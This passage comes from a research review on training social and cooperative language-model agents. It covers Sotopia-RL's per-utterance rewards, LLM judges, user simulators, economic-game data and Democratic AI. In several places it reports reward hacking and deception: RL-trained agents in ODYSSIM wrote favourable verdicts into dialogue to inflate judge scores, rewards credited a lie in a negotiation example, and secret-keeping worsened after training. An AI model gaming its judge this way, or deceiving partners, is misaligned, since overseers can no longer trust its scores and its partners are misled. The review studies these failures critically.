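$$s = \frac{r_t - m}{M - m}, \qquad \text{final reward} = \frac{s_{\text{goal}} + s_{\text{relationship}} + s_{\text{knowledge}}}{3}$$

In an invented example, Maya wants to borrow her friend Tom's car on Saturday, and Tom wants to keep it for himself. Maya asks about his weekend, then falsely tells him that no trains are running, then offers to fill the tank. Tom agrees. The judge's scores for Maya, also invented, are 9 for her goal, 2 for the relationship and 4 for knowledge. In each cell below, the first number is the relevant score multiplied by the utterance's contribution, and the second is the rescaled value.

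| Maya's utterance | Goal | Relationship | Knowledge | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about Tom's weekend | 3 → 0 | 1.33 → 0.67 | 4 → 1 | 0.56 |
| Claims that no trains are running | 9 → 1 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0.33 |
| Offers to fill the tank | 6 → 0.50 | 2 → 1 | 0 → 0 | 0.50 |

If the goal were the only dimension, the lie would earn the highest reward. Averaging the dimensions ranks it last because the claim did nothing for the friendship or for what Maya knew, not because it was false. If Tom had answered with sympathy and the judge had also given the claim full credit for the relationship, its reward would have been 0.67, the highest of the three.

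GPT-4o was instructed to rate how critical an utterance was to the result, not how good it was, and to take the partner's reply into account. A lie therefore gets credit if it helps produce the result.

The rescaling may also remove the score for the whole conversation. That score cancels out if the minimum and maximum come from a single conversation, as in the example. If Maya had scored 3 for her goal instead of 9, the products would be 1, 3 and 2, and the rescaled values would still be 0, 1 and 0.50. Taking the minimum and maximum over the whole training set would preserve the score. Yu and colleagues' description is consistent with either method.

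The reward model is then trained to predict these numbers by minimising squared error, as described earlier for outcomes on a scale. If it predicts 0.53 for the false claim and the label is 0.33, the loss is 0.04. GPT-4o produced the labels from the whole conversation, but the reward model receives only the dialogue so far, so its prediction must account for how the partner will respond.

Finally, Yu and colleagues trained the policy, which started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as did the reward model. The policy first learned to imitate GPT-4o's conversations. Then, at many points in those conversations, it wrote 16 possible next utterances, the reward model scored them, and GRPO made the higher-scoring ones more likely. This last stage didn't use the partner's actual reply, so any mistake in the reward model's forecast went uncorrected.

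### What the training improved

With GPT-4o as both partner and judge, the trained agent averaged 7.17 for goal completion on Sotopia's 14 hardest scenarios. GPT-4o scored 6.97 in the agent's role, and the best rival training method that Yu and colleagues tabulated scored 6.87. On the full set, the agent scored 8.31. Yu and colleagues describe both results as state of the art, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 8.42 on the full set and a rival method called EPO scored 8.41. On the hard set, a method in which the agent reasons at length before each utterance had reached 7.50.

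The lead over GPT-4o is also small compared with the variation between tests. Elsewhere, Yu and colleagues report a score of 7.39 for the agent, apparently with the same partner, judge and scenarios.

Comparisons between different rewards are more useful. The next table shows average scores on the hard set, with the imitation-only model as the partner.

| Reward used in training | Goal | Relationship | Knowledge |
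|---|---|---|---|
| None, imitation only | 6.76 | 2.49 | 3.37 |
| Goal, full score to every utterance | 5.61 | 1.84 | 4.14 |
| Goal, full score to one utterance | 6.64 | 2.74 | 4.93 |
| Goal, score divided among utterances | 6.74 | 1.82 | 3.83 |
| Goal, each utterance rated separately | 7.21 | 2.49 | 4.94 |
| Relationship, each utterance rated separately | 7.24 | 3.61 | 4.92 |
| Knowledge, each utterance rated separately | 6.93 | 2.56 | 6.06 |
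| Average of the last three | 7.81 | 3.41 | 5.53 |

Giving every utterance the full score made the agent worse than plain imitation. The finished agent also scored lower, at 6.69, when GPT-4o rated each utterance without seeing the rest of the conversation.

The relationship row is the most interesting for cooperation. An agent rewarded only for improving relationships did as well at achieving its goals as one rewarded for achieving them, and slightly better on the full set (8.33 against 8.11). Perhaps consideration for a partner often helps an agent achieve its goals. But GPT-4o scored both dimensions, and it may give friendly conversations higher scores on everything.

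The goal score is also sensitive to how the dimensions are combined. Doubling the weight of any one of the three dimensions lowered it to between 7.05 and 7.41. Adding believability as a fourth lowered it to 6.30, below the score for imitation alone. Yu and colleagues' own figures therefore seem to contradict their statement in the main text that the weights have little impact.

### How far to trust the judge

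An agent trained on one model's scores may learn what that model scores highly instead of how to deal with people. To check for this, Yu and colleagues had four other models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, score the conversations. All four scored the trained agent higher than the imitation-only one, by 0.86 to 1.49 points.

Goal completion rose by 1.48 points when the partner was GPT-4o but by only 0.17 when it was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With Claude, the average over all seven dimensions fell from 3.35 to 3.24.

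Yu and colleagues conclude that the agent did not learn to exploit its judge. The tests make a trick specific to GPT-4o unlikely, but they can't rule out one that works on language models in general. The human ratings matter more for assessing that second possibility. Four annotators from the team rated goal completion in 28 conversations per method, with two annotators per conversation, without knowing which method had produced which agent.

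| Training method | GPT-4o's score | Human score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOTOPIA-π, an earlier method | 6.84 | 5.41 | 1.43 |
| Goal reward only | 7.21 | 5.80 | 1.41 |
| Goal, relationship and knowledge | 7.81 | 5.89 | 1.92 |

Adding relationship and knowledge to the reward raised goal completion by 0.60 when GPT-4o scored the conversations and by 0.09 when people did. The 0.09 gain could easily be chance in so small a sample. For the final agent, GPT-4o's scores correlated well with the human ones, at 0.87, so they did distinguish better conversations from worse ones. But they were much higher than the human scores, and the gap was largest for the agent trained on the full set of GPT-4o's ratings. *SOTOPIA-π* (2024), which also used GPT-4's ratings for training, had already found that LLM judges overestimate agents trained for social interaction.

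Reliability also differs between dimensions. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues compared GPT-4's ratings with those of crowd workers on 200 conversations. Where models played the characters, the correlation was 0.33 for knowledge and 0.22 for secrets. They considered GPT-4 a reasonable substitute mainly for goals, finances and relationships. Knowledge makes up a third of Yu and colleagues' reward, but they used a newer judge. On 20 conversations, its ratings of single utterances correlated with those of four annotators at 0.64 to 0.77, while the annotators' ratings correlated with each other at 0.72 to 0.93.

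Training can teach a model to manipulate this kind of judge. *ODYSSIM* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained models in Sotopia by reinforcement learning, and some of them wrote the verdict into the dialogue, for instance by declaring that the relationship deserved a perfect score. An LLM detector found such remarks in roughly 20% to 25% of cases. Penalising them brought the detected rate close to zero, but subtler forms of cheating could have survived.

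Yu and colleagues' agent never trained against the judge directly, and nobody has reported this trick in its conversations. However, its average utterance grew from 37 words to 77, and its conversations grew from 14 turns to nearly the limit of 20. Yu and colleagues interpret this as richer interaction, but it might equally mean that the labels favour talking more.

### Whose success the score measures

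Even a perfectly reliable judge would mainly measure one agent's success at its private goal. In some scenarios that success requires cooperation, as when two strangers at a party both want to find out whether they have a friend in common. But in the antique chair scenario, the buyer wants to pay 80 dollars and the seller wants 90, so no price satisfies both, and the agent scores higher the more its partner concedes. Yu and colleagues note that a misleading claim can help an agent in a negotiation, which bargaining agents trained on profit also learned from their payoffs.

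The relationship score comes closest to measuring cooperation, because it falls if the agent damages its relationship with its partner. But it covers only one conversation, so Tom will like Maya just as much if he hasn't found out about the trains by the end. He also has no later conversation in which to refuse her, as he would in a repeated game, and the character has nothing to lose in any case.

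The reward did not include the dimension for breaches of social rules, which might cover Maya's lie. It also left out keeping secrets, and the trained agent got worse at that. Its secret-keeping score on the full set fell from −0.09 to −0.61, and to −1.31 in the version that gave the goal double weight. These drops are small on a scale that goes down to −10, but they show how training can worsen behavior on a dimension the reward omits. Yu and colleagues ran safety tests and found no increase in toxic language and no change in answers to moral questions, but neither test would catch a lie told to win a negotiation. They acknowledge that current tests may miss manipulation and deception.

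None of the seven dimensions measures fairness. Since the judge can score both agents, a developer could build a fairness measure from their two goal scores. Suppose one conversation leaves Maya with 9 and Tom with 2, and another, in which they agree to share the car, leaves each with 6. A reward based only on Maya's goal score is higher for the first conversation. The sum of the two scores is slightly higher for the second, at 12 compared with 11, and the product is twice as high, at 36 compared with 18.

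A goal score depends on how ambitious the goal was. If the seller of the chair gets 85 dollars, he has nearly succeeded if he wanted 90 but failed if he wanted 150. Equalising the scores would therefore reward whoever started with the more extravagant demand. Points in a matrix game have a fixed value, and price limits show what each side stands to gain, but Sotopia's goals, most of which GPT-4 wrote, have no such common measure.

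### When one model writes both parts

The simulated partner matters as much as the judge. *Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways to produce a conversation in Sotopia with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B, both long out of date. Either a single model received both characters' goals and wrote the whole script, or two agents each received only their own character's goal.

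The scripts looked much more successful than the conversations between separate agents. Characters haggling over a purchase reached a deal in 94% of the scripts, compared with 30% of the conversations, where agents often walked away when agreement seemed unlikely. When two characters had to find a mutual friend, the right name came up about 13% of the way into a script, because the writer had the answer from the start, and 39% of the way into a conversation between agents.

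When each agent could see the other's goals and secrets, success at finding the friend rose to about the level of the scripts, but success at haggling did not. Hidden information therefore explains the gap in finding the friend. The gap in haggling seems to arise because a single author writing both characters tends to bring them to agreement.

Zhou, Su and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the scripts and had it play one character at a time. The fine-tuned model reached a deal in 93% of cases but barely improved at finding mutual friends, because it had learned to guess names and state them as fact. It had probably also learned to give in rather than to negotiate, so counting agreements would overstate how well it cooperated.

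Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each agent only its own information, but other work has not. In *Self-Alignment of Large Language Models via Monopolylogue-based Social Scene Simulation* (2024), a model simulates the social effects of its own answer, then uses the simulation to criticise the answer. Zhou, Su and colleagues list this among the simulations with an all-knowing author. For advice about a quarrel, the simulation could usefully include the absent sister, but the model would have to write her part from her brother's account.

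### Partners trained on human conversations

Separate agents can still be poor stand-ins for people if both are chatbots trained to be helpful. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on customer-service tasks, where an agent based on GPT-5.5 had to help someone with a request. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people as customers, and 82.4% to 84.4% of the time with three frontier models playing the customers. Small models not trained for the role made the tasks too hard instead, lowering success by about 15 points.

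An agent that trains with such agreeable partners probably earns rewards for demands that a real person would refuse. Yu and colleagues trained their agent on conversations in which GPT-4o played both sides, so their data may have the same problem.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues tried to correct this in ODYSSIM by training models on human behaviour. They collected 21.4 million interactions from 62 public datasets, including chat logs and online discussions. When a conversation had no description of the speaker, they generated one from its first 60%, so that the description could not reveal the ending. After this training, the models wrote messages of about human length and used fewer stock phrases such as "I'd be happy to". They also used reinforcement learning to train a separate specialist for each benchmark task, starting from an ordinary chat model. The 8-billion-parameter version then learned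 to imitate the specialists' best answers.

In a separate test on 165 retail and airline tasks, that model reacted to a service agent much as real customers do, scoring 93.2 for similarity to human reactions, compared with 93.5 for real people. DeepSeek-V3.1 still scored slightly higher on an overall index that also covered task success and survey answers. The data over-represent English-language and Western sources, and Zhou, Sun and colleagues warn that a good imitation of average behaviour may not fit any particular group.

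Scores for social skill are less settled. Zhou, Sun and colleagues report 49.2 for their model on Sotopia's hard scenarios and 31.9 for GPT-5.5. Phan and colleagues ran the same collection of benchmarks and got 39.1 for that model and 70.9 for GPT-5.5 on its social dimension. The two studies may have used different tasks or judge settings, but a reversal that large is a reason not to rely on either ranking.

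Phan and colleagues' own simulator, MIMESIS, also learned from human conversations, some with participants' notes on why they sent a message and what they thought of the reply. From these, the researchers identified 13 habits that make real users difficult, such as changing the requirements halfway through or not answering a clarifying question. They rewarded the simulator for showing these habits at plausible moments.

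Agents trained with MIMESIS as the user scored an average of 29.5 across eight environments and nine simulated users that they had not encountered in training, compared with 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. They scored higher with all nine users, though the gain was small with some.

MIMESIS also offers a different way to assign credit to single utterances. Before each message, the simulator writes a private thought about the agent's last reply. A coaching model turns the thought and the message into a short note on how the reply could have been better. If $H$ is the conversation so far, $h$ the note and $y$ a token, roughly a word, in the reply, training gives that token the weight

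$$w = \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \pi(y \mid H, h) - \log \pi(y \mid H)]\big)$$

With $\beta = 1$, a token that becomes twice as likely once the agent has the note gets a weight of 0.67, and one that becomes half as likely gets 0.33. Training reinforces each token according to its weight, alongside the ordinary task reward. This raised the average score from 29.5 to 31.1. The credit here depends on how the listener took the speaker's remarks, whereas in Sotopia-RL an outside judge decides which remarks helped the speaker. Using the listener's reaction is closer to what cooperation requires, provided the simulated thoughts resemble real ones.

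However, all nine test users were models. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained assistants in the same way except for the user simulator, then had 283 people work with them. Simulators fine-tuned on real users' messages produced better assistants than chatbots told to play a user. Giving the chatbots detailed personas helped but did not close the gap, and using larger chatbots made no difference.

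This is good evidence that realistic partners are better for training, at least when training assistants. The people in these studies wanted help and the assistant's task was to give it, so their interests conflicted little. No one has tested whether the same realism would make an agent fairer to someone it is bargaining against. Ordinary chat logs are poorly suited to testing this because they seldom record what each person stood to gain or lose.

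## Records of how people play economic games

Economic experiments, unlike most chat logs, record how much each person could gain or lose from a choice. In many experiments the players also keep the money they win, so the results show how people act when generosity costs them money, which preference labels do not show. The results are therefore a promising source of behavioural data.

### Four standard games

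| Game | What happens | Usual reading | Other possible reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | One player divides a sum, and the other has no say | Giving shows altruism or fairness | Wanting to look good to the experimenter |
| Ultimatum | A proposer offers a split, and a responder accepts it or leaves both with nothing | Rejecting shows a dislike of unfair treatment | Spite or confusion |
| Trust | An investor sends money, the experimenter triples it, and a banker returns as much as he likes | Sending shows trust, and returning shows trustworthiness | Willingness to gamble, or simple generosity |
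| Public goods | Members of a group pay into a pot, which grows and is then shared equally | Paying in shows cooperation | Misunderstanding the payoffs |

The public goods game is a social dilemma for a group. Suppose four people have 10 dollars each, and the experimenter doubles whatever they pay into a pot and splits it equally among them. Each dollar paid in returns only 50 cents to the person who paid it, so each person always makes more by keeping it. If everyone pays in all their money, each ends with 20 dollars. If one person keeps his 10 while the others pay in theirs, he ends with 25 and they each end with 15.

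Comparing one person's choices across games can help separate motives. A proposer who offers 45 out of 100 in the ultimatum game but gives only 10 as a dictator was probably worried about rejection. An investor who sends nothing may distrust the banker or dislike risk, and the same person's choice in a gamble with no second player helps show which.

### From choices to a utility function

To infer a utility function, researchers choose a formula and look for the weights that would make a person's actual choices the best ones. In the inequity-aversion formula, a player loses $\alpha$ for each point she is behind. A responder who accepts $x$ out of 100, where $x$ is below 50, ends up $100 - 2x$ behind the proposer. Rejecting gives both players nothing and is worth zero. She should therefore accept when

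$$x - \alpha(100 - 2x) \ge 0$$

Suppose she rejects 20 but accepts 30. Rejecting 20 implies that $20 - 60\alpha < 0$, so $\alpha$ is above 1/3. Accepting 30 implies that $30 - 40\alpha \ge 0$, so $\alpha$ is at most 3/4. An offer of 25 would narrow the range, because she would accept it if $\alpha$ is at most 1/2 and reject it otherwise.

The remaining uncertainty matters if a developer uses the weight in a reward. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, an agent with guilt of 0.5 and envy of 1/3 should cooperate if it thinks its partner is more than 70% likely to cooperate. That threshold rises to 80% if envy is 3/4.

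The responder's answers can't be used to estimate her guilt, because she is never ahead of the proposer. A dictator can be ahead, but the formula fits the dictator game badly. Each extra point that a dictator keeps beyond an equal split adds 1 to her payoff and 2 to her lead, so the formula predicts that she will give half if her guilt is above 0.5 and nothing if it is below. Neither prediction matches a dictator who gives 20 or 30.

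People also contradict themselves, for instance by accepting 25 in one round and rejecting it in the next. Researchers allow for this by predicting a probability instead of a definite choice:

$$P(\text{accept } x) = \sigma\big(\lambda\,[x - \alpha(100-2x)]\big)$$

A higher $\lambda$ means more consistent choices. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the responder accepts an offer of 20 with probability 27% and an offer of 30 with probability 73%. The Bradley-Terry model uses the same function $\sigma$, so fitting an economist's utility function is much the same calculation as fitting a reward model. The main difference is in the data, since a responder who rejects an offer of 20 gives up that amount.

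Researchers can also check whether a person's choices fit any stable utility function. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses an index on which 1 means perfect consistency. In earlier experiments where people repeatedly divided points between themselves and someone else at changing exchange rates, average scores ranged from 0.860 to 0.967. People are evidently fairly consistent, though a consistently spiteful person would also score 1.

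### Same payoffs, different choices

A more serious difficulty is that people respond to how an outcome came about, which a formula based on final payoffs leaves out. The economists Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin showed this in 2002 with a series of two-stage games. *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2026) reprints the results. Player A either takes a fixed outcome or lets player B choose between two others. B chooses without knowing what A did, but B's choice counts only if A passed up the fixed outcome. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

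| Outcome A gave up | B's first option | B's second option | Share of B players choosing the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750, 0 | 400, 400 | 750, 400 | 6% |
| 550, 550 | 400, 400 | 750, 400 | 33% |
| 725, 0 | 400, 400 | 750, 375 | 62% |
| 550, 550 | 400, 400 | 750, 375 | 93% |

In the first two rows, B can give A another 350 points without losing any. Nearly every B player did so when A had given up an outcome that left B with nothing, but a third left A with 400 when A had turned down 550 each. In the last two rows, B loses 25 points by helping A. 38% of B players helped when A had given up an outcome that was bad for B, but only 7% did when A had given up the equal split.

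Within each pair of rows, B's options are identical, so any formula that uses only final payoffs must predict the same choice in both. The inequity-aversion formula also gets the first row wrong. It values the second option at $400 - 350\alpha$, which is less than 400 for a player with any envy, yet 94% chose that option. The envy weight inferred from an ultimatum responder may therefore measure her reaction to being treated badly and reveal little about how she feels about having less.

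The 6% also suggests that pure spite was rare among these players. The 33% harmed A at no cost to themselves after A had turned down a fair outcome, so their choice could be described as either enforcing fairness or taking revenge.

Players may also cooperate because they misunderstand the game. In 1995 the economist James Andreoni designed public goods experiments to separate kindness from confusion. He found that about three quarters of players cooperated and about half of these were confused about the incentives. Fitting a utility function to the confused players' choices would misrepresent their mistakes as preferences.

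### Models that predict how people play

Researchers can also train a language model on the records, without choosing a formula first. For *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) transcribed 160 psychology experiments into text, covering more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people, and fine-tuned the open model Llama 3.1 70B to predict the choices. The preprint, *Centaur* (2024), reports that the resulting model, also called Centaur, predicted the behaviour of new participants better than existing cognitive models did. The model also generalised to new cover stories, altered tasks and new domains.

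*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether similar behaviour indicates similar cognition, and argues that anyone assessing a fine-tuned model needs to examine its training data closely. The question about cognition matters more to psychologists than to a developer who only needs good predictions, but the training data matters to both, because a model may predict well only in situations that resemble the experiments it was trained on.

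A cheaper method changes the language model's instructions without retraining it. Manning and Horton's instructions gave GPT-4o a score from 1 to 10 for each of three traits: concern for the total payoff, self-interest and dislike of inequality. They searched for three sets of scores that would together reproduce people's choices in six of Charness and Rabin's dictator games. They tested the resulting agents on 20 of the two-stage games, and on eight new three-player games that they ran with 494 people. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between the share of agents and the share of people choosing an option.

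| Games | GPT-4o without traits | Fitted agents |
|---|---|---|
| Six dictator games used for fitting | 42 | 20 |
| Two-stage games, player A | 52 | 17 |
| Two-stage games, player B | 29 | 15 |
| Eight new three-player games | 26 | 21 |

The fitted agents predicted better throughout than GPT-4o without traits, but that was a weak baseline. In the two-stage games, guessing an even split between the options would have been off by 21 points for player A and 27 for player B, so the agents clearly beat that guess for player B but only narrowly for player A. Their advantage over GPT-4o without traits was smallest in the three-player games, which differed most from the games used for fitting.

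The content of the traits mattered. When Manning and Horton repeated the search using fondness for a television comedy, passion for taxidermy and swimming ability as the traits, no combination of scores made GPT-4o fit the dictator game data better than it did without traits.

Their largest test measured strategic reasoning rather than fairness. In the original game, two players each request between 11 and 20 coins and receive what they ask for, and a player who asks for exactly one coin less than the other gets 20 more. They changed the rules to create 883,320 variants and had people play 1,500 of them, chosen at random. On average, agents fitted to the original game gave people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability as GPT-4o without instructions, 1.38 times as much as a standard game-theoretic prediction, and 1.22 times as much as treating every request as equally likely. Because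 the sample was random, these averages should hold for the whole set of variants, though not necessarily for other kinds of game.

### Good predictions from the wrong motives

Similar agents can also represent individuals. In *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026) described a person to GPT-4.1 with a "type vector", a list of up to five scores from 1 to 5 for altruism, fairness, risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust. They compared the model's choices with 119,147 decisions by 78,657 people in ten roles, including roles in the dictator, ultimatum, trust and public goods games.

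For each of 1,734 people who had played at least five roles, the study looked for the single type that best matched all of their choices. To test this approach, it estimated each person's type from all but one of their games and predicted their choice in the missing game. The error was 1.11 times that of a conventional machine-learning model, which had the advantage of learning from other people's choices in the missing game. Copying the choice of a random person gave 1.43 times the error. For about a quarter of the 1,734, however, even the type that best fit all their choices missed by more than 10% of the available range on average.

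Three traits, risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust, were enough to reproduce most of the variation in each game. Altruism and fairness were not among them, although the games included dividing money as a dictator and responding to an ultimatum. Fairness was the best single trait for those two roles, but the other three did better across all ten roles. A model can evidently predict how much people give without including generosity as a trait. Jackson and colleagues warn that a good fit doesn't establish people's motives. This matters particularly for rewards, because an agent trained to be risk-averse could make the same offer as a fair agent until the risk disappeared.

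Another way to describe people is to extract traits from what they did. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (Na, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to read records of earlier games and score features of each player's behaviour from 0 to 10, citing evidence for each score. Another model used these profiles to simulate different people playing under new rules. The researchers kept the features that made the simulated results more like the human ones.

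The most useful feature for prediction in public goods games was how sharply a player cut her contributions after someone else contributed too little or caused conflict. Profiles with only this feature scored 65.5, compared with −1.0 without profiles, on a scale where 0 is an uninformed guess and 100 is the agreement expected between two groups of people. Including a player's tendency to make promises about future contributions made the predictions worse, even though it seems like an obvious sign of cooperation.

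Profiles worked less reliably in other kinds of game. When Na and colleagues used profiles from the coin-request games to simulate public goods games, the score fell to −68.0, far below that of an uninformed guess. Even within the coin-request games, the profiles improved predictions of the overall mix of requests but not predictions for each set of payoffs. Na and colleagues also did not check their feature scores against independent measures of the same traits. They note that a person who declines a financial offer may be distrustful, concerned about fairness or averse to risk, and the feature score depends on which of these the model infers.

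### Turning predictions into a reward

Centaur, the fitted agents, the type vectors and the behavioural profiles all predict what people do. None of these projects used its model as a reward to train another system. The models of human behaviour in the previous section were used in training, but they simulated the user while something else supplied the reward.

A developer could turn a prediction into a reward by scoring each action according to how likely a person would be to take it. Suppose the model predicts that 67% of people in B's position would give A the extra 350 points and 33% would not. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability, giving the points earns −0.40 and withholding them earns −1.11. A policy trained to maximise this reward would always give the points and never make the minority's choice. Training the policy to imitate the records directly would preserve the 67–33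 split. Neither method shows whether the majority or the minority was right.

The alternative is to infer a utility function from the records and reward the policy for maximising it. This can guide the policy in situations the records do not cover, but any mistake about the players' motives, such as treating confusion as kindness or retaliation as envy, carries over into the reward.

### What people do and what they approve of

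Predicting people accurately and producing behaviour they approve of may require different training. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compares 120 pairs of open models. Each pair consists of a base model, trained to continue text, and an aligned version of it that its maker had tuned further, typically with example answers and preference labels. The researchers measured the probability each model gave to the options that people faced, and which model's probabilities correlated better with people's choices. The table gives the number of pairs in which each kind of model did better, excluding pairs with unreliable predictions.

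| Human decisions | Base model better | Aligned model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over several rounds | 75 | 4 |
| Repeated persuasion by a seller | 32 | 4 |
| Price negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The same reversal appeared within single games. In the first round of bargaining, aligned models did better in 61 pairs and base models in 32. From the second round on, base models did better in 82 pairs and aligned models in 4. Asking the models to predict a human or adopt a selfish persona did not remove the base models' advantage.

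The researchers attribute this to annotators rewarding cooperative and socially acceptable answers, while people in long games also bluff and retaliate. The formula for the trained policy in the first section shows how this could distort a prediction. Suppose a base model correctly predicts that people retaliate 40% of the time. If the reward is 1 point higher for the forgiving response and $\beta = 1$, the trained model will predict retaliation only 20% of the time.

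This explanation relies on an inferred gap between conduct and approval, because nobody asked the players what they approved of. It also fits the long games better than the short ones. For one-shot games, the researchers found that predictions correlated with the Nash equilibrium at 0.41 for aligned models and 0.28 for base models. But the equilibrium of a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection, which annotators who favor cooperation would be unlikely to reward. "Normative" therefore refers here to both social approval and rationality as game theory defines it.

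Counting pairs also leaves out the size of the differences. The typical gap in correlation was 0.22 to 0.36 in bargaining, depending on model size, but only 0.04 to 0.11 in repeated matrix games. The aligned models learned from example answers as well as labels, so the comparison can't establish which of the two caused the change.

Even so, an assistant model is a poor stand-in for a person in a long negotiation. The overly agreeable simulated customers in the previous section are further evidence of this. A base model may be a better stand-in, but its accuracy doesn't justify using it as the standard for how an agent should behave.

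### Different societies and life outside the laboratory

Much of the evidence on economic games comes from students. Most of Jackson and colleagues' data came from classrooms, often with no money at stake, though they cite earlier work where such data broadly agreed with laboratory results. Including many countries doesn't remove the bias toward students if the players in each country are students.

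In 2001 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues published results from 15 small-scale societies, including foragers, herders and farmers. Average offers in the ultimatum game ranged from 26% of the money among the Machiguenga of Peru, who rarely rejected even low offers, to 58% among the Lamelara, who hunt whales in Indonesia. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, people sometimes rejected offers of more than half the money. The researchers connected this to local customs of gift-giving, in which accepting a large gift creates an obligation to the giver.

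A formula fitted in one society could badly misrepresent a choice made in another. Someone who rejects an offer of 60 out of 100 would have ended up 20 ahead of the proposer, so the inequity-aversion formula can explain the refusal only if $60 - 20\beta < 0$, which means the guilt parameter $\beta$ is above 3. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that $\beta$ is below 1. The refusal makes more sense as a way to avoid a debt, which the formula does not include. Pooling data from many societies would not solve this, because the average may not match the customs of any of them.

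Behaviour in games may also fail to predict conduct outside them. Steven Levitt and John List argued in 2007 that experiments can exaggerate generosity, partly because players know a researcher is watching and the stakes are usually small. They drew on List's work with sports-card dealers. In experiments, dealers gave better cards to buyers who offered more. Dealers with little reputation to protect did this much less in ordinary trade, when they did not know anyone was studying them.

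Matteo Galizzi and Daniel Navarro-Martinez (2019) tested whether people's choices in economic games predict how they behave elsewhere. The same people played several games, had real opportunities to help or donate, and answered questions about their past conduct. Their choices in the games explained little of their behavior when they could help or donate, or of the past conduct they reported.

Other studies have found a connection between how people play these games and how they behave elsewhere. Dean Karlan reported in 2005 that borrowers in Peru who returned more money to the sender in a trust game were less likely to default on their loans. The amount that people gave as senders was less informative, and Karlan suspected that it partly measured a willingness to gamble. In Ethiopia, Devesh Rustagi and colleagues found in 2010 that groups with more conditional cooperators, people who contribute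 if others do, managed their shared forests better.

Defenders of the games also point out that a single choice is a noisy measure. If half the variation in a game score and half the variation in a single act of helping are noise, a true correlation of 0.4 will appear as 0.2. Repeated measurements would reduce the noise, but a dictator game would still be unlike a loan. The games that succeeded in Peru and Ethiopia were close to the behavior they were used to predict. This fits Na and colleagues' finding that profiles predict best within the kind of game they came from.

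### A standard to copy or a fact to allow for

Copying people makes most sense where a custom works because everyone shares it. An agent dividing the proceeds of a joint sale in a village may reasonably follow the local rule, since a different rule could cause a quarrel even if it were equally fair. But the agent has to follow that village's custom rather than an average of many villages' customs, and the people who get less under the rule should also accept it. Records of play can't establish that acceptance, because people may follow a custom they wouldn't choose.

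A responder's rejections can also be compared with the offers she makes as a proposer. If she rejects 20 out of 100 but offers others 45, she is applying a standard that she follows herself. If she offers others only 10, her rejection is a poor guide to what is fair. This test requires records of the same person playing both roles, and some way to rule out that she offered 45 only to avoid rejection. Her offer in a dictator game, where the recipient cannot reject it, would help with that.

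Retaliation and mistakes are better treated as behavior to predict than as behavior to copy. In a public goods game, an agent that copied people's tendency to stop contributing would help reduce the group's cooperation, while an agent that predicted it could try to prevent it, for example by raising the problem before others stopped. Such predictions also help people who design games, since they can test rules on simulated players first.

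But an accurate model of people does not make an agent fair. A proposer that cares only about its own money would do best to offer the responder with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.1$ about 37 out of 100, because she would be too likely to reject a lower offer. In a dictator game, where she can't reject anything, the same agent would give her nothing.

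## Votes by players who live under the rules they choose

A responder in the ultimatum game can reject an offer, but she has no say over the rule for dividing the next sum of money. Voting on the rule would give her that say. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) used such votes to train a neural network to divide money among groups of four people. They rewarded the network according to how many of the group members' votes it was expected to win.

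The groups played a public goods game. In every round, one "head" player received 10 coins, and three "tail" players each received 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, depending on the group. Whatever the players put into the common fund was multiplied by 1.6, and a rule called a mechanism divided the total among them.

### One round under three rules

Suppose Ann has 10 coins, and Ben, Cara and Dan have 4 each. Ann puts in 5, Ben and Cara each put in all 4 of their coins, and Dan puts in 2. The fund holds 15 coins and grows to 24.

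An equal split pays everyone 6. A proportional split pays 1.6 coins for every coin put in. A relative split looks at the fraction of their coins that players gave up. If player $i$ starts with $e_i$ and puts in $c_i$, the payout is

$$y_i = 24 \times \frac{c_i/e_i}{\sum_j c_j/e_j}$$

The four fractions (1/2, 1, 1 and 1/2) add up to 3, so Ann and Dan get 4 coins each and Ben and Cara get 8 each. Each cell in the table shows the payout first, then what the player holds at the end of the round.

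| Player | Starts with | Puts in | Equal split | Proportional split | Relative split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 5 | 6, 11 | 8, 13 | 4, 9 |
| Ben | 4 | 4 | 6, 6 | 6.4, 6.4 | 8, 8 |
| Cara | 4 | 4 | 6, 6 | 6.4, 6.4 | 8, 8 |
| Dan | 4 | 2 | 6, 8 | 3.2, 5.2 | 4, 6 |

Under the equal split, Dan ends up with more than Ben and Cara because he held back half his coins. The proportional split removes that advantage but leaves Ann with twice as much as Ben and Cara, who gave all their coins. The relative split nearly closes the gap, but Ann would have ended up with more by keeping all 10 of her coins. If she had, the fund would have grown to only 16, and Ben and Cara would have received 6.4 each instead of 8.

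Koster and colleagues observed much the same incentives in an experiment with 756 people. Contributions fell over time under the equal split and rose under the proportional one. Under the relative split, tail players quickly learned to contribute, but head players did not increase their contributions and gave less when the others were poorer.

### How a vote differs from a label

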